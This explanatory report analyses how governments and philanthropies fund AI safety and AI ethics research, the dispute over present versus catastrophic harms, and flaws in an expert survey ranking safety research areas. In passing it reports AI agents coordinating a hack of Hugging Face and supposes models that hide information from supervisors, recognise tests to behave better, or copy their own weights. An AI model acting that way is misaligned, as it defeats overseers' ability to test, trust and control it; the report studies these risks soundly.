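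Technical safety research has fared rather well since the change of government, at least on paper. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which OSTP was legally required to produce, came out in August with an updated list of critical technologies that includes twelve subfields under AI. Two of them are "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security", as The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports. Swarm intelligence and autonomous command and control are also listed. The subfields are only illustrative, and OSTP has promised more detailed plans for each technology.

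### DARPA, CAISI and the 2026 budget

The research programme that the Action Plan recommended seems to have become AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA run in close collaboration with CAISI. According to *All AI News and AI Intelligence*, a 2026 news roundup, the programme's aim is to make AI more reliable in high-stakes settings, understandable to its operators and secure in contested environments. The agencies first set out the problems in a report on the critical challenges of AI for national security, then asked universities what they could contribute, with replies due by 22 June 2026.

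Eleven months after the Action Plan, AI Forge was still collecting information. A call for proposals, a review and the research itself would normally follow.

DARPA can move faster on its own. In February 2026 it invited proposals for CLARA, a programme on AI with strong assurances. Daigle's *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (2026) explains that companies tend to add logical reasoning tools to an existing large language model, and that DARPA considers the safeguards in such systems weak. DARPA wants researchers to build learning and logical reasoning together from the start, so that a system's conclusions come with proofs a person can follow. This resembles ARIA's bet on mathematical proof in Britain and faces the same difficulty of describing the world accurately.

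CAISI's main role in the Action Plan is to test models, help write standards and advise other agencies. It can affect what researchers study by showing where current tests fail, but DARPA and NSF, rather than CAISI, usually pay university scientists.

The budget figures suggest different priorities from the list of themes. Federal spending on scientific research as a whole is set to fall in 2027, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The $5bn is for the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research. That is 250 times the planned budget of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The two sums have different purposes and probably cover different periods, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the government values each programme.

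According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, OSTP director Michael Kratsios summarized the Action Plan to Congress in January 2026 as three priorities: fewer barriers to innovation, dominance in energy, and exports of American technology. He did not list safety research. Interpretability and control have a secure place among the government's research themes, but there is little sign so far that they receive a large share of its spending.

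### The European Union and Canada

The European Commission drafts *work programmes* for Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme. These describe each call for proposals in detail, and a committee of national governments votes on them. Outside experts then score the proposals for excellence, impact and quality of implementation, and the Commission awards the grants. One funded project is the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities, institutes and companies that began work in 2022, led by a German centre for computer security. Its subjects include robustness guarantees, privacy and human oversight.

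Because many governments have to agree on a work programme, one election is unlikely to overturn it. That gives researchers some security, but also makes it hard for the European Commission to add a topic when AI changes suddenly between work programmes.

In Canada, researchers propose some projects and the government directs others through the Canadian AI Safety Institute, created in 2024 with C$50m over five years. The National Research Council carries out the government-directed projects. CIFAR, a research organization that also runs much of Canada's national AI strategy, supports the projects that researchers propose. One CIFAR-funded team is studying how courts can deal with AI-generated evidence, and another is working on language models that work poorly for speakers of some dialects.

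The dialect project would fit poorly in Britain's AI Security Institute, where ministers ruled out work on bias, or under the current American plan. The three governments have the same scientific knowledge but have made different decisions about what "safety" covers, and scientists had no special authority over those decisions.

### Is open competition too slow?

The best argument for open competition is that researchers know things officials don't. An official may never have heard of a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a specialist can propose it and several others can judge whether it is plausible. A team of grantmakers as small as Coefficient Giving's could not have that range of knowledge. Competition also opens funding to people the funder doesn't already know.

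Critics reply that the process is too slow for AI, and the Trump administration agrees with them about research in general. In July 2026, OSTP urged agencies to look beyond "slow consensus peer review", back individual scientists and create more agencies modeled on DARPA, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*.

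The timing of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme only partly supports the complaint. NSF published the call on 27 February 2023, closed it on 26 May and announced the awards on 31 October. Review took a little over five months, within NSF's six-month target, and the whole process took eight. Horizon Europe's rules allow five months to tell applicants the outcome and eight to sign the grants. The Future of Life Institute, a small charity with almost no bureaucracy, took more than seven months to go from call to payments in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave its first answers much faster in 2025, but it was responding only to short expressions of interest.

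The stages before and after peer review take much longer than the review itself. The consultation for the 2023 national plan opened in February 2022, and the plan came out in May 2023. After review, NSF allowed teams up to three years for a small project and four for a large one. One project that tests its methods on small-scale autonomous cars seems to run until July 2027, more than four years after the call, based on a copy of its NSF award record. If NSF had halved the review time, that project would have finished about two and a half months earlier.

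Teams publish during their grants, and NSF requires annual reports, so the first results can appear before 2027. But an agency that wants faster results would gain more from shorter first grants, with extra money for projects that remain useful, than from speeding up review.

The complaint that peer review favours established fields is harder to answer. A new field has few experts who can review proposals, and a proposal in a familiar style is easier to defend before a panel than one that might be either brilliant or confused. Many of the first awards went to robotics and control, which is consistent with the complaint, but the wording of the call could explain the pattern just as well.

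NSF has some protection against timid reviewers. It asks them whether a project is original or "potentially transformative", and the programme officer need not follow their scores, though this helps only if the officer is willing to depart from them. An agency can also accept proposals outside its listed topics, as the Alignment Project did.

Giving more power to individual programme directors would help unusual ideas, but it would make the choice of projects depend more on whoever appoints the directors. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) warns that two recent White House documents could disrupt which scientists and projects get federal money. Peer review makes it harder for officials to favour a particular laboratory or reject an awkward project within a theme. This protection matters more for AI safety than for most sciences, since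 some of the most useful results would be unwelcome to a government trying to win an AI race. But peer review has never protected a theme the government wanted to drop, because reviewers see only the applications that a call allows.

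## Present harms, future catastrophe and the competition for resources

Britain and the United States no longer ask for research on bias in AI, but they still ask for technical work on controlling AI. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety are on course to reach six times their 2024 level. People who study discrimination, surveillance or working conditions have long suspected that fear of a future disaster takes money and attention that their subjects need. Those who fear such a disaster reply that the world still spends far too little on preventing it.

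Academics usually call research on present harms *AI ethics* and reserve "AI safety" for research on systems that might escape control or cause a catastrophe. The worst catastrophes are *existential risks*, which would kill everyone or permanently end people's control over their future. The two sides disagree about the moral question of which work deserves the money and the factual question of whether one kind of work really takes money from the other. People on both sides have been willing to answer the factual question without checking the evidence.

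### The case for starting with present harms

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess people's sex from photographs. The programs misclassified lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time. Deborah Raji, who studies how outsiders can audit AI, later repeated the test with Buolamwini. The three companies in the original audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two companies that were not in the original audit misclassified 31% and 22.5% of these women.

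That example illustrates most of the case for prioritizing present harms, which people can study in ways that are impossible for human extinction. Anyone can identify whom the software fails. The evidence is observable, and a company that disputes it can rerun the test. Researchers could also check whether the remedy worked, using the unaudited companies as a rough comparison group.

Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and in a 2022 article for *Wired* she attacked the billionaires whose donations were steering AI research towards imaginary superhuman systems. In *Scientific American* in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed what they would study instead, including wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Raji complained the same year that the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that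 we could start working on today". An editorial in *Nature* likewise told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

On this view, affected people should also help choose the research. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* states the belief that "the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say" in its future. The principle is partly about fairness and partly about knowledge. A warehouse worker knows when scheduling software leaves no time to lift safely, but a laboratory that never asks workers won't think to test for it. Some writers from outside the rich countries go further. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on a UN agreement about digital technology, quotes a description of the existential-risk outlook as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of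 actual suffering".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explained why they thought there was time to work this way. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories. They expected hospitals, firms and courts to adopt AI only as fast as institutions can change, however fast the models improve, which would give people a chance to notice failures and correct them. They preferred resilience to measures that would put control of AI in a few hands. They also complained that safety researchers concentrate on what models can do and know very little about how criminals use them, a research gap that either camp could fill.

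The argument from slow adoption has weakened a little since then. Coefficient Giving mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, over several days. This did not depend on any hospital or court adopting AI. Raji and others also argued in 2022 that fears about loss of control assume AI works far better than deployed systems often do. They were right about many of the systems then in use, and a program that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud is still harmful, but their argument is a poor guide to the most capable models of 2026.

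Asking for observable evidence also raises a more general problem. A funder who pays only for research on harms that people have already suffered will never prepare for the first case of any harm, which is tolerable when that first case is small.

### The case for starting with catastrophe

The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) with a rule from ordinary risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Airlines study faults that would cause a crash once in millions of flights more closely than faults that would only inconvenience passengers.

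In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. If this is right and a research programme lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99%, the programme saves an expected 800,000 of the about eight billion people now alive, without counting anybody born later. Few programmes against present harms could save as many lives.

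The case for prioritizing future catastrophe is stronger if the damage would be irreversible. A company can retrain a biased model and a court can compensate the people it hurt, though often late and badly. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned in *Science* in 2024 that people might "irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". If that happened, nobody would be able to apply the lessons of the accident. In its call on AI governance, as copied by Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving includes ["permanent disempowerment or extinction"] among the extreme risks it considers plausible, but acknowledges that scientists still dispute how large those risks are.

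Research also takes time, and later funding can't replace time already lost. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagined astronomers discovering an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, and asked whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. Coefficient Giving similarly thinks that money organizations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need months or years to hire people and make plans. The asteroid comparison takes the disputed point for granted by assuming that a catastrophe is coming on a known date. Nobody can calculate when, or whether, AI will escape control. But a long lead time is a reason to start early even when the date is uncertain.

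Markets and voters may not support research on catastrophic AI risk by themselves. A company that prevents a global disaster gets only a small part of the benefit, because most of the people it saves are not its customers. Commercial demand is weakest for research that might show a product should not exist. Political demand looks weak too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, concluded that campaigns about extinction have not mobilized the public for long. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the risk relates to their own lives. They worry more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

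A philanthropist can treat weak public demand for research on future catastrophe as a reason to fund it. That is harder for a democratic government, because voters who care most about present harms have given it some reason to spend their taxes on those harms.

The weakest part of the case for focusing on catastrophe is the assumed reduction in risk of a hundredth of a percentage point. The figure of 800,000 lives depends entirely on that reduction, yet no experiment could distinguish it from zero, or from a small increase caused by research that made dangerous systems easier to build. Supporters can fairly answer that refusing to guess amounts to guessing zero, but a budget built on such a guess should allow for an error of a factor of a hundred.

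### What each side buys with $10m

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, is the clearest example of a funder that starts from present harms. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* sets out a five-year plan with five priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Under security, it mentions driverless cars and automated credit decisions, but not loss of control of AI.

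In September 2026 the Humanity AI coalition offered $10m, in grants of $75,000 to $1m, for projects led by the people AI affects. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) suggests projects such as workers organizing for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace, or artists auditing an AI system. In an announcement by Humanity AI (2026), Beth Goldberg, the coalition's executive director, described the call as an invitation to "the communities living with AI's consequences".

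Coefficient Giving recently made an initial grant of $10m to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved the money 12 days after first talking to him.

| | Humanity AI | Coefficient Giving's AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $500m over five years | $351m in 2025, over $1bn expected in 2026 |
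| Who sets the agenda | People whom AI affects, within the foundations' themes | Grantmakers, who judge research plans themselves |
| Recent large grants | $3m for a project on giving communities a voice in AI | $160m for Resolution, over $70m for Redwood Research, $68m for the research group Epoch AI |
| What it turns down | Research with no community leadership or action | Good proposals outside its main bets |

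Coefficient Giving committed $352m to its AI safety portfolio in August 2026 alone, about 70% of what the ten Humanity AI foundations plan to spend in five years. These totals do not cover everything each camp receives, because governments, universities and companies also fund both kinds of work. The Humanity AI foundations also fund a good deal of work that is not research.

Much of the difference between budgets for present harms and budgets for preventing catastrophe comes from whether funders think remedies already exist. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organizations, including DAIR, the AI Now Institute and a centre that trains journalists. AI Now is a policy group that wants companies and governments to answer for AI's effects on labour and the climate. Funders of such groups think that many remedies already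 exist and that the victims lack the power to demand them. Funders who put catastrophe first pay for research because they think nobody yet knows how to control a very capable system.

Neither portfolio is limited to one kind of harm. Coefficient Giving also offered $10–30m for work on health and wellbeing as AI advances, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is at most 3% of what it expects to spend on AI safety this year.

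### An experiment on the claim of distraction

Buolamwini has argued that calling hypothetical harms more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A committee of Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, although it did not rule out catastrophe. This *distraction claim* needs its own evidence, because resources and attention can grow for both present and future harms at the same time.

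The best-known test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

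If the distraction claim holds for public opinion, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms.

| Question about immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
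| How much would they matter? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it counts against the distraction claim. The −0.42 supports the claim but narrowly missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It did not recur in the third and largest study, where participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The headlines did have some effect, since they made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.

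The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated this as settling the question. In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he wrote that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect opinions shortly afterwards, but they cannot show the effect of years of coverage. In the main results, people also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas someone with a fixed budget can spend more on one only by spending less on another.

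Public concern does not decide most grants. Good Ventures supplies most of the money Coefficient Giving directs, so its founders' opinions matter more to AI safety research than those of the 10,800 participants in the survey experiments. Buolamwini's claim was about resources and legislation, which the participants did not control.

### What the grants show

The limited direct evidence on grants gives little support to the idea that work on present harms has lost funding overall. Public attention to extinction from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33m over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200m for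 work on AI's current effects, and Humanity AI's $500m followed in 2025.

These are some of the best-known organizations in the field, and a small group that lost its funding would not appear in such a list. Foundations may also have started preparing their August grants before the spring. Funding for work on present harms grew, but it might have grown even more if nobody had been talking about extinction, or less if that talk made donors notice AI. The release of ChatGPT probably raised interest in both present harms and extinction risk.

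Money spent on preventing an AI catastrophe might not otherwise have gone to work on AI's present harms. Coefficient Giving weighs AI safety against global health and farm animal welfare, so a dollar it moves into AI safety is more likely to come from malaria prevention than from audits of facial recognition. It says it is also increasing its giving to health and animal welfare this year. The foundations behind Humanity AI work on inequality, education and the arts, and there is no sign that they planned to fund alignment theory.

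Displacement is easier to imagine where one body has a fixed budget or a fixed amount of time. But neither of the governments that dropped bias is a clear example of it. Britain's AI Security Institute gave other present harms more prominence at the same time, and the Trump administration would presumably have objected to work on diversity even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. The clearest example of lost attention may be Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. However, the American executive order on AI from the same autumn covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks.

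AI safety and AI ethics may compete for skilled people more than for any other resource. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. A computer scientist who can find hidden behaviour in a language model could probably also audit a hiring system, but an ethics organization funded by a $500,000 grant will struggle to match a safety organization's salary. Safety work would then draw researchers away from ethics work even if every ethics budget were growing. To find out whether this happens, somebody would have to follow the careers of researchers who could have worked in either field and compare the offers they received.

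### Two research communities that rarely meet

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics. A language model then removed papers that matched a term by accident. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both.

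Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random.

The separation is real, but some of the results are less striking than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign that contact depends on a handful of people. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence comes from the way scientists collaborate in general. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used terms from both fields, so how separate the camps appear depends a good deal on how one counts these authors.

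None of this measures whether one field displaces the other. Two groups can work separately because they have different training and go to different conferences, without either taking money from the other. The two fields produced almost the same number of papers, together about 6% of everything the conferences published. The obvious place for either field to recruit more researchers is among those publishing the other 94%.

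*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about one another. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on safety, many of them from laboratories' websites. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By this measure, 95.4% of papers did neither to any real extent. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other field's approach, and 59 did serious work to connect the two fields.

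A low score is not a fault in most of these papers, since a researcher developing a faster way to audit credit decisions has no reason to discuss superintelligence. The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and their agreement with the model was at first only moderate to fair. It became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. Still, the open hostility seen in newspapers seems to be rare in research papers. It is more common in ethics (1.48% of papers) than in safety (0.34%).

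### Proposals for joining the two

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, argued that the division between near-term and long-term concerns was a mistake because the two are connected, so work on one can help with the other. A regulator that learns to inspect today's systems, for instance, will be better prepared for stronger ones.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone showed in 2020 that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate choices. A researcher may study present or future capabilities, immediate or distant effects, well-established or speculative harms, and harms of every size or only extreme ones. These choices can be combined in different ways. For example, a study of how today's recommendation software will affect democracy over fifty years involves a present capability and a distant effect. The Hugging Face hack was a present-day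 event of limited size, but people who fear loss of control have good reason to study it. A funder that makes the four choices separately may find that it objects to research on speculative harms but not to research on severe ones.

In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas went further and suggested that the camps could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people support the same practice for different reasons. One person might support a law requiring companies to report AI incidents so that victims can be compensated, and another might support it to get early warning of systems that resist control. Their different reasons will strain the agreement when somebody has to decide which incidents to report first or whether the reports should be public.

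Roytburg and Miller want joint conferences, and tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to remove its safeguards and treats groups of people fairly. They also suggest exchanging methods. Tools for examining a model's internal workings could help ethics researchers with audits, and safety researchers who want a system to follow "human values" could learn from people experienced in asking communities what they value.

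Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose something more modest, which is to look for shared problems without trying to change the communities or their philosophies. They accept that some disagreements are legitimate and that confrontation is sometimes useful. They did not study funding, though they admit it may be the main cause of the hostility. All these proposals leave a gap here, because a researcher who wants to work on both kinds of harm needs a grant, and a funder on either side can still call half of the project irrelevant.

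### A shared problem: what a clean test proves

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the largest opportunity in research on what safety tests can establish. Among the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two, about three-quarters of those from each side raised the subject. One group on the ethics side complained that "many benchmarks do not have a clear definition of what they claim to measure". On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes, tools for reading a model's internal signals, might detect whether a sentence contains a negation rather than whether it is true.

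Suppose a government wants to use a chatbot to advise people on welfare benefits. Testers try 1,000 questions and find no seriously harmful answers. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. If the chatbot answers a million questions a day, that still allows up to 3,000 seriously harmful answers.

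An ethics researcher will ask who wrote the 1,000 questions. If only 20 came from speakers of a minority dialect, passing all 20 shows only that the chatbot's failure rate for that group is below about 14%. A chatbot that gave bad advice to one dialect speaker in ten would still have a fair chance of passing.

A safety researcher will worry about rarer failures. If the system deliberately hid information from its supervisors once in 10,000 conversations, it would pass the 1,000-question test about nine times in ten.

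Both researchers need more trials aimed at the right cases, but they have a deeper worry that the calculation assumes the test questions are a random sample of real use. That assumption fails if researchers write neat questions while real claimants write in a hurry and leave things out, or if the model recognizes a test and behaves better during it. More test questions of the same kind would not fix either problem.

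One project could work on both failures by comparing test results with records of real conversations. It would need claimants' consent, privacy protections and access for outside auditors, all of which the two researchers could share. They would divide the rest of the work. Claimants and their advisers would help decide what counts as harmful advice, and specialists in deceptive behaviour would try to work out how models recognise that they are being tested. Humanity AI lists evaluations for overlooked communities among the work it might fund, and Coefficient Giving already pays for research on models that mislead their testers. Either funder could support the project under its own priorities, but claimants would have to lead part of it to qualify for money from Humanity AI, which excludes pure research.

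### A trade-off that remains: open models

Some conflicts between the camps are technical, and research may remove them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalized groups. Better methods might avoid this bias. They sensibly advise studying how safeguards interact, which would cost little by either funder's standards.

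The conflict over open-weight models is harder. When Humanity AI funds a project that relies on AI models, it gives priority to open ones. Teachers who want a tutoring system in a language that large companies serve badly, for example, can adapt an open-weight model themselves, run it on their own machines, and keep it if the company that made it raises its prices or loses interest. Outsiders can also examine the model without asking permission. For people who think the main danger of AI is the power of a few firms, this independence is nearly the whole aim.

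Once a model's weights are public, anyone free to modify the model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A person who fears biological weapons or uncontrollable agents will accept this for a small tutoring model but not for a model that can plan a serious attack. Developers therefore have to decide about each model separately, before they release its weights.

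Some compromises reduce this conflict without ending it. A developer can release a model in stages, first to vetted researchers and later to everyone, or can leave dangerous material out of the training data. A funder can pay for small open models that do one job well. But keeping the strongest models closed would still leave the teachers with weaker tools or dependent on a company they do not control, while opening those models would expose everyone to misuse by the least scrupulous users. More research on tamper-resistant models might shrink the problem, and both camps could reasonably fund it. Until that research succeeds, a funder that makes grants for building or releasing powerful models has to decide which of these harms it would rather accept.

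## What happens when experts rate research areas

Funders who disagree about which harms matter could still ask which research would work, and researchers are the obvious people to answer. Collecting each researcher's ratings separately also avoids a weakness of the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors never had to rank one topic above another.

The fullest attempt so far to have experts rate AI safety research areas is a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical safety research into 105 areas in 20 categories, ranging from hardware security to fairness. They began with a published review of open problems in language models and revised the list with about 15 experts. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate the areas, and 53 did.

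Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. For each area, they marked their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn in economic damage.
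- *Tractability*: an additional investment of about $10m in the area over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. This roughly resembles the formula for marginal value. Neglectedness has no separate score, but the word "additional" gives respondents some room to rate an area lower if they know it already has plenty of money.

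### The ranking

The ten leading areas are below, with the number of people who answered each question in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
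| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that earlier tests missed or that models hide | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring groups of interacting AI agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of such groups | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
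| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

O'Brien and colleagues concluded that experts prefer practical work on testing, monitoring and forecasting to theory. They also identified areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance. Access control had the widest gap between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75). It means restricting who and what can reach a model's weights, for instance by requiring several people to approve each request. Securing the hardware and software supply chain scored 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability, and preventing a model from copying its own weights to another machine scored 4.00 and 2.75.

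For the hard security problems, O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes that cost more than $10m and last two to five years. That may be right, but they did not ask respondents what $50m would achieve. A respondent might have rated access control low because $10m is too little, because two years is too short, or because the work belongs to engineers at AI companies who already know most of what to do. A bigger grant would help in the first case and a longer one in the second. In the third case, a regulator or insurer might do more good than a research funder.

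### How far one answer can move an area

Forecasting emergent abilities ranked first based on three importance ratings, all 5s, and four tractability ratings. If one of the three importance raters had given a 3, the average importance rating would have been 4.33 and the promise score 18.42, and the area would have ranked sixth. With a 4, it would have ranked third.

Six of the ten leading areas have at most four ratings on each question. If individual answers have a standard deviation of one point, which is within the range seen in the survey, then a promise score based on four ratings per question has a *standard error* (the typical error due to who happened to reply) of about three points. First and tenth place are only 3.25 points apart, so the order within the top ten means very little.

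Averages from small groups also tend to be extreme, because one or two unusual raters can pull them up or down. Of the 76 areas that got a score, eight had only three ratings of importance, and all eight finished in the top twelve or the bottom nine. If three ratings were enough to place an area accurately, some of the eight should have finished in the middle.

The score for the sixth-placed area, finding missed or hidden abilities, is much more reliable. Sixteen people rated it and largely agreed, so the standard error is about 0.8, and another group of similar experts would probably have given it a score between 17 and 20. A funder has better reason to trust this sixth place than the first place of an area with three raters. If O'Brien and colleagues had required seven ratings on each question instead of three, monitoring AI agents would have come first and finding hidden abilities second.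 Only one other area from the published top ten, measuring groups of agents, would have stayed on the list.

The published table of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they included only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 averaged less than that on tractability: the safety of interacting agents (3.86) and the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models (3.50). The second also appears in their table of important areas that are hard to advance. Two other areas, on communication between AI agents and on models that accommodate several sets of values, met the cut-off and should have taken their places. Readers can find and correct the mistake because the full results are in an appendix.

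### Different people rated different areas

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments across 105 areas, an average of only 5.2 per area. Each respondent rated about ten areas, so the specialists who rated cybersecurity were mostly not the people who rated interpretability. A difference between two areas' scores may therefore come from the raters and not the research.

Multiplying the two ratings exaggerates differences in how people use the scale. Someone who answers "agree" to both questions gives an area 4 × 4 = 16, while someone who answers "strongly agree" to both gives it 25. The two may hold the same opinion and differ only in how readily they choose the end of a scale, but the nine-point difference between their scores is about as large as the gap between the first- and fiftieth-ranked areas.

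Tests for weapons, deception and hacking ranked second, third and fifth. All three belong to a single category in which each area had three or four raters, presumably the same few people each time. All the areas on interacting AI agents ranked in the top 30, which O'Brien and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing concern. But most of those areas had five to seven ratings, so the rankings may just reflect that half a dozen specialists in the subject think well of it.

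O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited first authors of papers they had chosen as examples of each area, asked people to rate the areas they knew best, and told them that the answers would help guide funders. This gave researchers an obvious reason to rate their own fields generously. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues call this "broad optimism", but few researchers are likely to consider their own subject useless or hopeless.

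Self-interest clearly did not determine every rating. The people who rated the theory of deep learning, which tries to explain why neural networks learn as well as they do, gave its four areas only 2.00 to 2.67 for importance. Perhaps they thought the work was worth doing for reasons other than preventing a hundred deaths. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not compare ratings from people who work in an area with ratings from people who don't. A box marked "I work on this" would have allowed the comparison without revealing names.

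The preference for practical work over theory is partly due to these small groups of raters. For deep learning theory, it is based on three ratings per question. The low rankings of decision theory, formal verification and the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about are better supported. Those areas ranked between 53rd and 59th, with ten or eleven raters each. Four practical areas concerned with the science of evaluation had 14 to 16 raters each and averaged at least 3.8 on both questions. The high ratings for these four areas as a group are probably the most dependable result in the survey, but the order of the areas within the group is less dependable.

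### What an average conceals

Building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically, the approach behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, ranked 45th, but the twelve specialists who rated it disagreed sharply about its tractability. Their average score for tractability was 3.33 and the variance was 2.97. Only one set of twelve answers fits both figures: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. This means five specialists strongly agreed that $10m would bring real progress, while three strongly disagreed. A funder who read only the ranking would see a mediocre area and miss this disagreement.

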